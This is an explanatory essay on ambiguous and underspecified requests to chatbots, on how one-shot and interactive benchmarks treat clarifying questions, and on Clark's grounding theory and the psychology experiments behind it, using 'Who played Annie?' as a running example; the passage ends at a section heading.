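# Clarifying questions, one-shot benchmarks and the grounding theory of communicative success

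## What are ambiguity, clarification and one-shot benchmarks?

"Who played Annie?" has a different correct answer for each of three films. Aileen Quinn played the title role in 1982, Alicia Morton in the 1999 television film and Quvenzhané Wallis in the 2014 remake. A person who types the question into a chatbot probably means one of these films but has not said which. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned to produce replies from a very large body of text. It can either answer anyway or ask which film the person means.

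Researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the replies. Many benchmarks have no way to give credit for a clarifying question, though some do. Psychologists who study conversation have developed grounding theory, an account of how two people come to understand each other, in which a question such as "Which film?" is ordinary and useful. The two fields share several terms but do not always use them in the same sense.

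### Ambiguous and underspecified requests

An ambiguous request has two or more reasonable readings that call for different responses. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there are three films and the answer depends on which one the speaker means. "Is *Annie* a musical?" can be answered without knowing which film the speaker means, because the answer is yes for all three. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, use "Who played Annie?" as their example of "version" ambiguity, where one work exists in several forms. They distinguish this from cases where unrelated people share a name and cases where the speaker has left out a time, as in "Who was the president?"

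Questions like this are common. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) paid crowdworkers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. In the most carefully checked portions, more than half of the questions had more than one plausible answer. Some of this ambiguity is hard to spot. For example, the first Harry Potter film has two plausible release dates, because it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and went on general release on 16 November.

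An underspecified request leaves out a detail needed to respond as the user wants. "Order the 1982 *Annie* on disc and have it sent to my sister" identifies the film and the errand, but nobody can carry it out without the sister's address. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish such requests from ambiguous ones. An ambiguous request, they say, can still receive a complete answer under each of its readings, while an underspecified one cannot succeed until somebody supplies the missing detail. They work with agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Their examples are office requests such as "List top customers", which doesn't specify whether "top" means revenue or number of orders.

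People leave such things out without noticing. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research assistant, and looked at 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. The most common addition was a limit on time, place or population (45% of the 176), followed by a precise technical term (37%) and a preference about the answer (33%). The study had only three participants, so these percentages are only a rough guide to what users in general leave out.

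Authors disagree on how ambiguity and underspecification relate. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous when the problem the user wants solved is uncertain, and underspecified when the facts of the case are uncertain. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) instead makes ambiguity one kind of underspecification. The two are hard to separate in "Who played Annie?" because one missing detail, the year, also produces the three readings. That question is both ambiguous and underspecified, while the example of the disc for the sister is only underspecified.

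*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* adds that ambiguity tends to be easy to notice, because the competing readings are present in the request. That seems overstated. The Harry Potter case counts against it, and only someone who has heard of more than one film with a character called Annie would notice that "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, build this dependence on knowledge into their definitions. World ambiguity is the number of correct answers a question has. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?", which has two correct answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Model ambiguity counts only the correct answers that a given model has a real chance of producing. If the possible readings of "Who played Annie?" are the three films, its world ambiguity is three,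 but its model ambiguity is one for a model that has learned only about the 2014 film. On average, even the strongest model that Tang and colleagues measured could produce clearly fewer correct answers than exist. A model may therefore fail to ask because it lacks knowledge of the other answers.

### Four ways to respond

A system can guess which film the user meant and reply "Aileen Quinn" without stating the guess. That answer satisfies a user who meant the 1982 film, but one who meant the 1999 film gets the wrong name and no sign of the error. Su and Cardie therefore object to single best guesses, because they contain hidden assumptions about what the user wanted and can lead to further errors in whatever the user does next.

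Stating the assumption takes a few more words. "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn" is still a guess, but the user can see what the system has assumed and correct it. To notice a mismatch, the user has to read the qualifying phrase and realise that it matters.

The system can also list every reading with its answer: Quinn in 1982, Morton in 1999, Wallis in 2014. Min and colleagues designed their test around this response. A model has to find all the plausible answers and pair each with a lightly edited version of the question that fits only that answer. They preferred this to asking a clarifying question because the user gets every answer at once and the session stays shorter. *ASQA* (2022) asks for the same content as one readable paragraph. The ambiguous questions it started from had between 2 and 46 readings each, and it left out 417 questions with more than six because so much material would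 not fit into a coherent text. The three actresses fit into one sentence, but there is also a 1977 stage musical and a 2021 production, *Annie Live!*, so a system that tries to list every reading has to judge where to stop. A list can also be more than the user wanted. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "overresponse" for a reply that goes beyond what the other person reasonably asked for, and a page of cast lists would probably be one. Listing helps even less when the request calls for an action, since a system with the money for one disc cannot order all three.

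Or the system can ask, "Do you mean the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film?" The user has to take another turn to answer, but then gets the one name they wanted, if the system knows it.

Some real replies combine these types. "Aileen Quinn, if you mean the 1982 film. Or did you have another one in mind?" includes both an assumption and a question. When Su and Cardie had a language model sort replies by type, they told it that the categories could overlap, so a reply like this counts as both an answer and a clarifying question.

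### Clarifying questions, follow-up questions and refusals

A clarifying question is a question about what an earlier utterance meant or left out, asked before acting on it, such as "Which film do you mean?" "Would you like to know who played Miss Hannigan too?" is a follow-up question, because the asker is looking for further information and assumes the earlier words were clear.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) describes a test for clarifying questions from the linguists Benotti and Blackburn. If a question sounds awkward after "O.K.", it is likely to be a clarifying question. "O.K., would you like to know who played Miss Hannigan too?" sounds fine, but "O.K., which film do you mean?" sounds awkward, because "O.K." signals that the speaker has understood and the question shows that they haven't.

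The test helps, but the distinction is still not always clear. In the 2025 study by Shaikh and colleagues, three of the researchers labelled the same conversations by hand, and much of their early disagreement was about this distinction. It is also hard for language models. When the 2023 team had GPT-4 label utterances without any examples, it scored 0.40 on clarifying questions, where 1 means that it found all of them and mislabelled nothing else as one. With a few examples in the prompt, the score rose to 0.85. Researchers now often use language models to count clarifying questions, so published rates depend in part on the quality of the instructions.

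In a refusal, a system declines to answer, for example by saying "I can't tell you that" or "I don't know". A clarifying question such as "Which film?" identifies the missing information, which the user can supply in one word, while a refusal may leave the user to work out what was wrong with the request. A statement such as "I would need more information to answer that" falls between the two, because it indicates a gap without asking about it. Su and Cardie group such statements with refusals.

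In Tang and colleagues' paper, a "clarification" is a rewritten request, not a question to the user. For example, "Who played Annie in the 1999 film?" is a clarification of "Who played Annie?" A clarification must have exactly one answer, and that answer must also be a correct answer to the original question. "Who played Miss Hannigan in the 1999 film?" has one answer, but it is not a correct answer to "Who played Annie?" Rewrites that lead to the same answer count as the same clarification, so each correct answer to the original question corresponds to one clarification. This suggests that a clarifying question is good if any direct reply to it turns the request into one of these rewrites. "Which of the three films?" meets that standard, but a reply to "Could you be more specific?" may leave the request ambiguous.

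### One-shot benchmarks, hidden intents and simulated users

A one-shot benchmark grades a single reply to each prompt, and a model that asks a question gets no answer. The benchmark grades the reply against a gold answer, which it treats as correct. If the gold answer to "Who played Annie?" is "Aileen Quinn", a reply containing that name is marked right and "Alicia Morton" is marked wrong, whichever film a real user might have meant.

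The one-shot format suits questions with one clear answer, and test designers long assumed that their questions were of this kind. As of 2020, Min and colleagues knew of no test of general factual question answering that allowed for more than one answer due to ambiguity. Yet they calculated that annotators who answered the same question in their source collection of Google searches agreed only 49.2% of the time, largely because the questions were ambiguous. A gold answer in such a collection can reflect just one annotator's reading of the question. AmbigQA fixes this by storing a separate gold answer for every reading, but it is still a one-shot benchmark, so a model that asks "Which film?" gets no reply. Newer kinds of test still rely on clear questions. Wen and colleagues describe the existing benchmarks for AI research assistants, which search the web and write long reports, as built from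 questions carefully written to be complete.

In other benchmarks, the tested model can ask a clarifying question and get an answer. The designers choose one reading of the question as the user's hidden intent, which the model cannot see. They also supply a simulated user, a program (usually another language model) that answers the model's questions based on that intent. Suppose the hidden intent is the 1999 film. When the model asks which film the user means, the simulated user replies that it is the one from 1999, and the model can then answer "Alicia Morton".

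*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) follows this plan. The tested model sees only the request and the conversation so far, and each possible reading is equally likely to be the hidden intent. With three possible Annies, a model that always answers "Aileen Quinn" would be right a third of the time. Some of the simulated users are deliberately unhelpful, giving uncertain, contradictory or off-topic replies, as people do.

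Designers differ in how much they let a simulated user say. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the simulated user has a stored clarifying question and its reply. If the model's question means the same as the stored one, the simulated user gives that reply. Otherwise it returns only "irrelevant". Pu and colleagues give their simulated user the full original task. It answers questions about the details they removed and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. A simulated user whose only stored question is about the year might return "irrelevant" when asked "Did you see it on television?", while a person who had forgotten the year might still give an answer that points to 1999.

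### Three senses of "grounding"

The word "grounding" has several unrelated meanings in this literature. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) distinguishes five, three of which are easy to confuse here.

In the study of conversation, grounding is the joint process by which people make what was said part of their common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and take each other to share. If a user is thinking of the 1982 film and the system happens to guess the same one, the film is not yet common ground, because neither has shown the other which film they mean. Once the system has asked "Which film?" and the user has answered "The one from 1982", each can take the other to know which film is under discussion. In grounding theory, communication succeeds when both parties believe that the addressee has understood the speaker well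 enough for current purposes.

Philosophers more often use "grounding" for the link between words and the world, whatever makes "Quvenzhané Wallis" the name of a particular woman. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this referential grounding and ask whether a language model's text can have it. Answering this question would not tell us which Annie a user means. But Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that the two senses of "grounding" are related, because speakers may use the same words for different things and have to work out together what they are talking about.

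Engineers use "grounding" to mean linking an answer to stored information, which in practice often means that the documents a system cites support what it has written. A well-grounded answer can still miss the user's point. For example, "Aileen Quinn", with a link to a page about the 1982 film, is supported by its source but doesn't help someone who has just watched the 2014 one. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the answers of all three systems they tested met the original need substantially less well. For the two systems whose citations they could check, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not fall significantly.

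A listener who hears "Who played Annie?" and asks "Which film?" is often cooperating well in the conversation. Many tests of language models mark the same question as a failure, because they compare the model's reply with an expected name and include no one to answer its question.

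## When has communication succeeded, according to grounding theory?

According to grounding theory, someone who types "Who played Annie?" hasn't asked the question until a listener understands it and gives some sign of having understood. The psychologist Herbert Clark developed the theory with colleagues at Stanford University in the 1980s. *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989) set out its central model, and *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) extended it to telephones, email and other media.

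Both papers compare conversation to things people can only do together. Ann can shake a stick by herself, but if she pumps Bob's hand while he is unconscious, they have not shaken hands. Clark and Schaefer think that telling somebody something or asking a question also takes two people. The speaker and the listener each perform their own part, and Clark and Schaefer call the result a contribution.

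### The contribution model

Clark and Brennan take their main example from a collection of secretly recorded British conversations. A man they call Alan says, "Now, um, do you and your husband have a j- car?" A woman they call Barbara replies, "Have a car?" Alan says "Yeah", and Barbara says "No".

A contribution needs both a presentation phase and an acceptance phase. Alan's sentence, including its false start, is the presentation phase. He offers it for Barbara to consider, assuming that if she gives strong enough evidence, he can believe she has understood. In the acceptance phase, Barbara gives that evidence, assuming that once Alan notices it, he will believe she has understood. Here the acceptance phase begins with a sign of trouble, "Have a car?", and ends only when Barbara starts to answer and Alan lets her answer stand.

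In the model, Barbara asks her question because of the state she is in when Alan stops talking. In state 0, a listener hasn't noticed that the speaker said anything. In state 1 she has noticed but hasn't heard the words correctly, in state 2 she has heard them but doesn't understand what the speaker meant, and in state 3 she understands. She can be in different states for different parts of one sentence. Clark and Brennan put Barbara in state 3 for the first part of Alan's question and in state 2 for the last phrase. In Clark's (1996) retelling in *Grounding*, she is unsure whether she heard that phrase at all, which sounds more like state 1. Both the speaker and an observer have to infer the listener's state from what she does next.

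A specific question makes the inference easier. In another recording that Clark and Schaefer analyse, one speaker asks what they should do about "this boy", the other says "Duveen?", the first confirms with "m", and the second then answers. "Duveen?" shows that the listener has understood everything except which boy. "Which film?" would do the same for "Who played Annie?" In the model, such a clarifying question is part of the original question's acceptance phase. It is also a contribution of its own, which the other person accepts by replying.

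Clark and Brennan concede that "ask" has two senses, so there are two answers to when Alan asked Barbara whether she had a car. "Ask" can mean uttering an interrogative sentence, which Alan did at once, or getting the addressee to recognise that one wants certain information, which took him two more turns. They adopt the second sense, and they can point to how odd it is to say that Ken asked Julia whether she was coming if she couldn't hear him. The philosopher J. L. Austin had similarly claimed that nobody has warned a person who didn't hear the warning. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this requirement less plausible for "asks whether" than for verbs such as "congratulate", which name a hearer. The dispute is partly about what "ask" means, but in either sense Alan could not expect an answer until Barbara had understood him.

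Clark and his colleagues say that speaker and listener aim for a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. They call this standard the grounding criterion. The belief must be mutual, not just held privately by each person, and that seems to require an endless list: each believes it, each believes that each believes it, and so on. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the first four lines of such a list contain 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for ten, which nobody could keep in mind. One solution, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, is to base the belief on shared evidence. If two people have agreed aloud to meet at the British Museum at noon, the agreement shows each of them both the plan and the fact that the other knows it.

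The phrase "well enough for current purposes" makes the criterion achievable. Computer scientist David Traum's *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems* cites a proof that no number of acknowledgements can guarantee perfect mutual belief when messages may get lost. People settle for less than perfection, and how much less depends on what they are doing.

### Why silence is not enough

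Listeners report only the misunderstandings they notice. Clark and Schaefer therefore reject the simpler theory that speakers watch for signs of trouble and otherwise assume that the listener has understood. In their example, Ann says "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might hear "She's sleeping", or think that Ann means Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case Bob believes he has understood, so he doesn't object, and from then on he and Ann hold different beliefs about what she told him.

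People therefore look for positive evidence as well, and Clark and Brennan describe three common kinds. The most obvious is an acknowledgement, such as "uh huh", "yeah" or a nod. By saying "uh huh", the listener passes up a chance to ask about what came before, which implies that they had no need to. Acknowledgements are frequent. In an analysis that Clark and Schaefer report of speaking turns of 30 words or more, listeners gave one after a median of nine words.

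The second kind is a relevant next turn. An answer shows that the listener took the earlier words as a question, and usually shows at least partly how she understood it. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a speaker asks how much Norman "gets off", meaning time off work, and is told "only Friday and Monday". A reply of "about six hundred pounds a month" would have exposed a misunderstanding. In another, somebody asks who evaluates a property, and the partner names the building society's surveyor. This answer reveals a misunderstanding, so the questioner can correct it by saying that he meant the person who decides the asking price.

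The third and most basic kind is continued attention. Barbara keeps looking at Alan and doesn't frown, turn away or hang up the telephone. Clark and Schaefer could not test how much attention contributes, because their transcripts recorded only sound, not gaze or gesture. They also list two stronger kinds of evidence. In a demonstration, the listener shows what she has understood, for instance by paraphrasing it. In a display, she repeats the speaker's words exactly.

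If every utterance required positive evidence of understanding, the exchange of evidence would never end. "Uh huh" is itself an utterance, so the first speaker would have to show that he had understood it, perhaps with another "uh huh", and so on. Clark and Schaefer answer that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. When one speaker reads out the book number "F six two", the other repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much" and moves on. The evidence weakens from a full repetition to a single word to a change of subject. Clark and Brennan add that the series can stop because the weakest kinds of evidence are not separate utterances that need accepting. Barbara's "No" accepts Alan's question by answering it, and continued attention involves no words.

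### Least collaborative effort

The older view of efficiency in conversation was roughly that listeners would seldom need to ask anything if speakers chose their words properly, which makes all this checking look wasteful. The philosopher Paul Grice held that speakers should say as much as the purpose requires and no more, and should be brief. Clark and Brennan use the term "proper utterance" for the ideal that follows from such rules, an utterance that the addressee will understand readily and fully.

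They give three reasons why real speakers fall short of it. Speakers are short of time, so they start a sentence and correct it as they go, or say "what's his name" and carry on. They also make mistakes, like Alan's "j-". Sometimes they don't know enough about the listener to find the right words. In one experiment, a speaker identifying an abstract figure for a partner said "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a rising tone, inviting the partner to say whether the description was good enough.

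Clark and Brennan replaced the old rule with the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark had proposed with Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs in 1986. It says that people try to minimise their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both have accepted it. A rough description and a quick check can take less work in total than a perfect description. The principle also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own slips. Alan can correct himself in a word or two, but the pair need extra turns if Barbara has to point out the slip.

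"Who played Annie?" fits the third reason. A user who has heard of only one film can't reasonably be expected to research the history of the musical before asking about it. If the listener knows of three films, it takes less effort for the listener to ask a short question. But the principle doesn't justify every question, because each additional turn counts as effort. A listener who can already tell from something said earlier which film the speaker means wastes both people's time by asking.

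### How purpose and medium change the criterion

The criterion refers to current purposes, so it changes with them. The gist is enough for most talk, but every digit of a telephone number matters. Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. People giving an address break it into pieces and wait for confirmation of each. In one recorded call, a speaker gives "forty-nine Skipton Place", hears "forty-one" in return, and corrects it before going on to the postal district.

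Two people can also hold different standards at the same time. A five-year-old may be satisfied that he understands how to play a game while his father still has doubts and keeps testing him. Users asking about the three *Annie* films could differ in the same way. An idly curious user may accept any of the names, while one who is about to have the name engraved on a trophy needs the name from the right film. The listener can't tell from the words "Who played Annie?" which user is asking.

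The medium changes how much effort it takes to reach the standard. Clark and Brennan compare media on eight points: whether the two people share a place, can see each other, can hear each other, receive messages as they are produced, can both send at once, keep their turns in order, can reread earlier messages, and can revise a message before sending it. Face-to-face conversation has only the first six, and email has only the last two. Clark and Brennan derive eleven kinds of effort, which they call costs, from these differences.

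| Cost | Who pays | What happens in writing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation (planning the words) | Speaker | Letter writers can take their time over each sentence |
| Production | Speaker | Typing takes more effort than speaking, and handwriting takes the most |
| Reception | Addressee | Reading is generally harder than listening, except perhaps for complicated instructions |
| Understanding | Addressee | An email's reader has to reconstruct the context and recall what it answers |
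| Start-up | Both | The sender needs the right address, and the addressee may not look for some time |
| Delay | Both | A pause costs nothing in email or letters, but as much at a keyboard as on the telephone |
| Asynchrony (loss of exact timing) | Both | Nobody can time an "okay" to a particular word |
| Speaker change | Both | The cost is high in live typing and higher in email |
| Display (pointing, showing) | Both | Writers can't nod or point, though a letter can carry a picture |
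| Fault (the harm a mistake does) | Both | Readers excuse mistakes less easily, because the writer had a chance to revise |
| Repair | Both | In email and letters, corrections that depend on the other person become very expensive |

These costs trade off against one another. When changing speakers takes more effort, people put more into each turn and check understanding less often. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people using email, faxes and letters tend to ground larger stretches at a time than people who are talking. Clark and Brennan cite a comparison in which tutors on the telephone got a student to identify a part before saying what to do with it, while tutors at a keyboard put both into one instruction. Silence is also harder to interpret in email. A sender who gets no answer can't tell whether the addressee never received the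 message, didn't read it, didn't understand it, or chose not to reply. Audiences cannot reply to broadcasts or newspapers, so reporters have to imagine what their audience already knows, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that grounding is impossible in these media.

A chat window with a language model most resembles the live keyboard conference on Clark and Brennan's list of media. The user has to read a question such as "Which film?", type a reply and wait. A clarifying question therefore takes more time and effort than it would face to face, but much less than it would by letter. An answer based on a wrong guess does little harm if the user spots the error immediately, but a good deal if they find out a week later.

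### What a correct guess achieves

Grounding theory sets a more demanding standard for successful communication than two older accounts, under which a speaker could stop sooner. The accounts differ most clearly over guesses. An example with two people avoids the question of whether a machine can believe anything. Suppose someone texts a friend "Who played Annie?", meaning the 1982 film. The friend knows of all three films, picks the 1982 one on a hunch, and replies "Aileen Quinn".

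The first of these accounts comes from Grice, whose article "Meaning" (1957) proposed that a speaker means something by intending to affect a hearer through the hearer's recognition of that intention. Later philosophers took this to imply that communication succeeds when the hearer recognises what the speaker intended. By this test, the friend's correct guess is at least close to success. On a strict reading, the friend matched the intention without recognising it, as someone can pick the right card without knowing which it is. On a lenient reading, the friend only needed to reach the right interpretation. Neither reading requires the sender to find out which film the friend had in mind.

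In *Pursuing and Demonstrating Understanding in Dialogue*, DeVault and Stone trace grounding theory back to Grice's view of conversation as rational cooperation, in which doing one's part includes showing how one has understood. Grounding theory adds that the speaker must have reason to think the listener understood.

Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher who introduced common ground as a technical notion, gave the second account in 1978. When somebody makes an assertion, its content joins what the participants take for granted, unless somebody rejects it. Once the friend has written "Aileen Quinn" and no objection has come, the two of them share the information that Quinn played Annie. This works well if the friend guessed the right film. But if the person had meant the 1999 film, they would not object either, because they didn't know the name. The rule would again add something to common ground,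 but the friend would take it to be a fact about the 1982 film and the other person would take it to be a fact about the 1999 one. Ann and Bob had the same problem with "She's leaving".

Stalnaker was describing idealised speakers, so the objection doesn't refute him on his own terms. He also changed his account considerably in 2002 and 2014, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*. The remaining disagreement is about whether silence is enough to accept an assertion, as on Stalnaker's 1978 view, or whether the listener must give some sign, as Clark and Schaefer require.

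The friend's correct guess doesn't meet the grounding criterion, because a friend who knows he is guessing doesn't believe that he has understood. He and the person asking are like two men in an example from Geurts (2024), who learn from separate emails that Betty is coming to town, so that neither knows that the other knows.

The friend can repair this without asking a question, by naming the film in his answer. If the person then replies "Thanks, that's the one", each has evidence that the other means the same film. Under grounding theory, this kind of evidence is needed for communication to succeed, and a clarifying question is only one way to get it.

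The criterion depends on what the two people believe, and they can both be wrong. The Gricean test avoids this weakness. Suppose the friend has heard only of the 1982 film and confidently answers "Aileen Quinn" to someone who meant the 1999 one. Both now believe that the friend understood the question, so the criterion as worded is met even though he misunderstood it. The attempt fails the Gricean test, whether or not anyone notices. Clark and his colleagues would reply that they are describing how people decide to move on, and that people reopen a matter when a mistake comes to light. That is a reasonable defence of the theory as psychology, but as a definition of successful communication, the criterion probably also needs to require that the listener has in fact understood.

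### Traum's objections and grounding acts

Traum wanted a model that a computer could use during a conversation, and he found that the contribution model didn't supply one. In his main example, a planner gives orders for a freight train. In one version she says "Move the boxcar to Corning", adds "and load it with oranges", and then hears "ok". In the other she hears "ok" after each half. On Clark and Schaefer's account, the first version contains one presentation and the second contains two. Both versions open with the same words, so a listener who has heard only "Move the boxcar to Corning" can't tell whether the presentation is over. Clark and Schaefer accept that participants can often identify the end of a contribution only by looking back. This is workable for an analyst with a transcript, but not for a program that has to decide what to say next.

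Traum's second objection concerns where acceptance ends. If each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the last, the series eventually reaches one that needs almost none, and Traum asks how anyone could distinguish this from a case that needs none. This seems to me his most serious point, because continued attention is meant to separate the model from Stalnaker's default, and on a telephone line continued attention may just be silence.

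Traum also doubts the ranking of evidence. Clark and Schaefer place exact repetition above paraphrase, but a person can repeat words without understanding them, so a paraphrase is usually the better sign. They also place "uh huh" above a relevant next turn, but DeVault and Stone observe that a follow-up can be quite good evidence of how somebody understood, while a bare claim to understand may be unreliable. Traum's test is whether the next turn would have made sense without the earlier one. "Only Friday and Monday" would be baffling without the question about Norman, so it is strong evidence that the listener understood the question. A remark that would have fitted anyway is weak evidence, because the person may not have been listening.

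His replacement divides the work into seven grounding acts: initiate, continue, acknowledge, repair, request repair, request acknowledgement and cancel. A speaker can perform each with a single utterance. A program records the state of each unit of content and updates it after every act. "Who played Annie?" initiates a unit, which now awaits acknowledgement. "Which film do you mean?" requests a repair, so the unit now needs a repair from the first speaker and then an acknowledgement from the second. "The 1999 one" is the repair. "Alicia Morton" acknowledges the repair by answering the question, and the unit counts as grounded. In the freight example, "Move the boxcar to Corning" initiates a unit in both versions, whatever comes next. He stipulates that the acts themselves need no acceptance, which removes the regress.

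This makes the model usable, and Traum and his colleagues built it into a working dialogue system. Traum acknowledges its limits. Content is either grounded or not, with no degrees between. It can be hard to tell which act an utterance performs, since repeating "forty-nine" may confirm the number, correct it or query it. Many requests for repair, such as "Which film do you mean?", also show partial understanding, but the model cannot split a unit into the part the listener has understood and the part in doubt. The model also suits speech better than other media. In one set of spoken problem-solving dialogues, over 93% of substantive turns received some grounding response from the partner, compared with 41% of communications in a task where people typed in a virtual world and shared a whiteboard.

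To allow for such differences, Traum sketches a formula for how useful it is to perform an act *a* in order to ground some content *m*:

U(a, m) = GC(m) × [G(a, m) − G(m)] / C(a)

GC(m) is the grounding criterion, which here measures how important it is to ground the content. G(m) is how well grounded the content already is, G(a, m) is how well grounded it would be after the act, and C(a) is the cost of the act, including the effort of understanding it and any repairs it leads to. For "Which film?", GC(m) is small if the user is just curious and large if they are about to spend money. The difference in brackets shrinks if earlier messages have already made clear which film is meant. The formula evaluates each act separately, so a speaker would still have to compare the question with alternatives such as naming the film in the answer. Traum offers the formula as an initial attempt and points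 out that "grounding criterion" refers to two different quantities, how much grounding is enough and how important it is to reach that level.

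## What happens when people cannot ask each other?

Grounding theory predicts that someone who listens to a whole conversation without taking part will understand it less well than the participants, because she can't stop the speaker and ask questions. Psychologists have tested this mainly with puzzles in which one person describes the correct arrangement of some objects and another tries to reproduce it, so that misunderstandings show up as objects in the wrong place.

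### How pairs settle on a description

The best-known of these puzzles uses tangrams, geometric shapes that vaguely resemble people or animals. Partners have usually never seen the shapes before, so they start with no common ground about what to call them, as *Direct and indirect linguistic measures of common ground in dialogue studies* explains.

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes an experiment with eight pairs of Stanford students. Partners sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same twelve figures on cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and described them one by one until the other, the matcher, had put their own cards in the same order. The two could talk as much as they liked. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time. Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round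 and 8 in the last. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one, and only 2% of placements were wrong.

The director who tried out "the person ice skating that has two arms?" did so in his second round, and by the fourth he just said "the ice skater". *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a later experiment in which one pair needed 54 words and six turns for a figure at first, but only four words and two turns by the sixth round.

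In the first round of the 1986 experiment, matchers asked for more description on 36% of placements, often with very little effort. One matcher, told to find "the rabbit", said only a drawn-out "uh". The director added that it was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and she said "Okay". By the last round, matchers asked for more on only 3% of placements. The share of placements completed with the simplest possible exchange, one description followed by something like "okay", rose from 18% to 84%.

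Some of the saving has nothing to do with agreement. The last of twelve figures is easy to identify in any round because it is the only one left. But elimination should help equally in every round, whereas descriptions shortened by 4.6 words with each later position in the first round, 1.0 in the second and only 0.4 in the sixth. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that by then the pairs were relying on descriptions they had already accepted, which worked wherever the figure came in the order.

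Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite an earlier experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer in which speakers who repeatedly referred to the same figure shortened their descriptions only if the listener could speak in return. This suggests that practice alone does not explain why directors got briefer, though Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had no silent matchers of their own to compare.

### Hearing every word without taking part

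Michael Schober and Herbert Clark added an overhearer to the tangram task in 1989. A director again told a matcher how to arrange twelve figures, over repeated rounds. The overhearer heard every word and tried to arrange the same figures, but could not speak. *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding* (Clark and Krych, 2004) reports that the overhearers made more errors than the matchers.

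In Clark's terms, overhearers are spectators with no rights or responsibilities in a conversation, such as a silent audience or a minute-taker who cannot interrupt. *It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (2024), which applies the idea to trained language models, takes the 1989 result as evidence that participants and overhearers understand by different processes. Participants build an understanding together, while overhearers receive only the product.

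Both listeners heard the same words, so the wording alone can't explain the difference. It probably depends on whom the director was addressing and when the description ended. A director describing the sleeping rabbit moves on when the matcher says "okay". An overhearer who saw the figure as a snail might still be looking for the ears, and she will get no more help. If she were allowed to speak, a single "uh" might prompt the director to say more.

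A less interesting explanation is that overhearers don't try as hard because nobody is waiting for them. A second kind of experiment helps address this possibility, because its silent listeners received instructions meant for them and had their own task to finish.

### Building from live and taped instructions

Clark and Krych asked directors to explain to builders how to make simple models from six to eight large Lego blocks. The director had a finished model that the builder couldn't see. 28 pairs could talk freely, but for half of them a low barrier hid the builder's hands and blocks from the director. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders later worked from the recordings, which they could pause and rewind as often as they liked. Every pair made ten models.

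| Condition | Average time per model | Models with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Live talk, director sees the blocks | 90 seconds | 5 of 140 |
| Live talk, blocks hidden | 194 seconds | 7 of 140 |
| Taped instructions | 245 seconds to build, after 274 to record | 39 of 100 |

When directors could see the blocks, pairs worked about twice as fast but were hardly more accurate. Pairs who couldn't share a view made up for it by talking more, averaging 450 words per model against 213. Much of the extra talk was checking. A builder would put a block in the right place, describe where it was, and wait for a "yeah". On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, this checking took 21% of the time when the blocks were hidden and 5% when they were visible.

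When directors could see the blocks, builders often asked questions without speaking, by holding a block still just above the spot where they thought it belonged. Directors responded to nearly all of these gestures, either by confirming or correcting the placement or by going on in a way that implied an answer. Seeing each other's faces made no significant difference to speed, so in this task at least, the useful evidence of understanding came from what builders did with their hands.

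The tapes had a much larger effect on accuracy. The fairest comparison is with the pairs whose blocks were hidden, because those directors couldn't see what the builder was doing either. Those pairs got 5% of models wrong, while the builders who used tapes got 39% wrong. The most accurate taped pair did only as well as the least accurate pair who could talk.

Most of the errors seem to be the directors' fault. Clark and Krych took the worst recording, from which the first builder had got all ten models wrong, and gave it to a second builder, who got nine wrong. They checked only one recording this way, but the result suggests that the instructions were inadequate and that careful listening couldn't make up for it.

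The tape experiment therefore tests something different from the overhearer experiment. Schober and Clark kept the words the same and changed who could respond to them, so their result shows what a listener loses when a speaker adapts to somebody else. In Clark and Krych's study the words changed too, because a director with no listener could not find out which parts of his description were unclear. The tapes show how much worse a speaker's instructions can be when there is nobody to adapt to.

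Despite both results, people can sometimes be understood without feedback. Clark and Krych point out that newspaper reporters and novelists are, and suggest that professional writers have learned to write and revise in ways that prevent misunderstandings. The students had no such training and were speaking off the cuff about an oddly shaped Lego model. They might have done better with something simpler.

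### How often people ask, and what they ask

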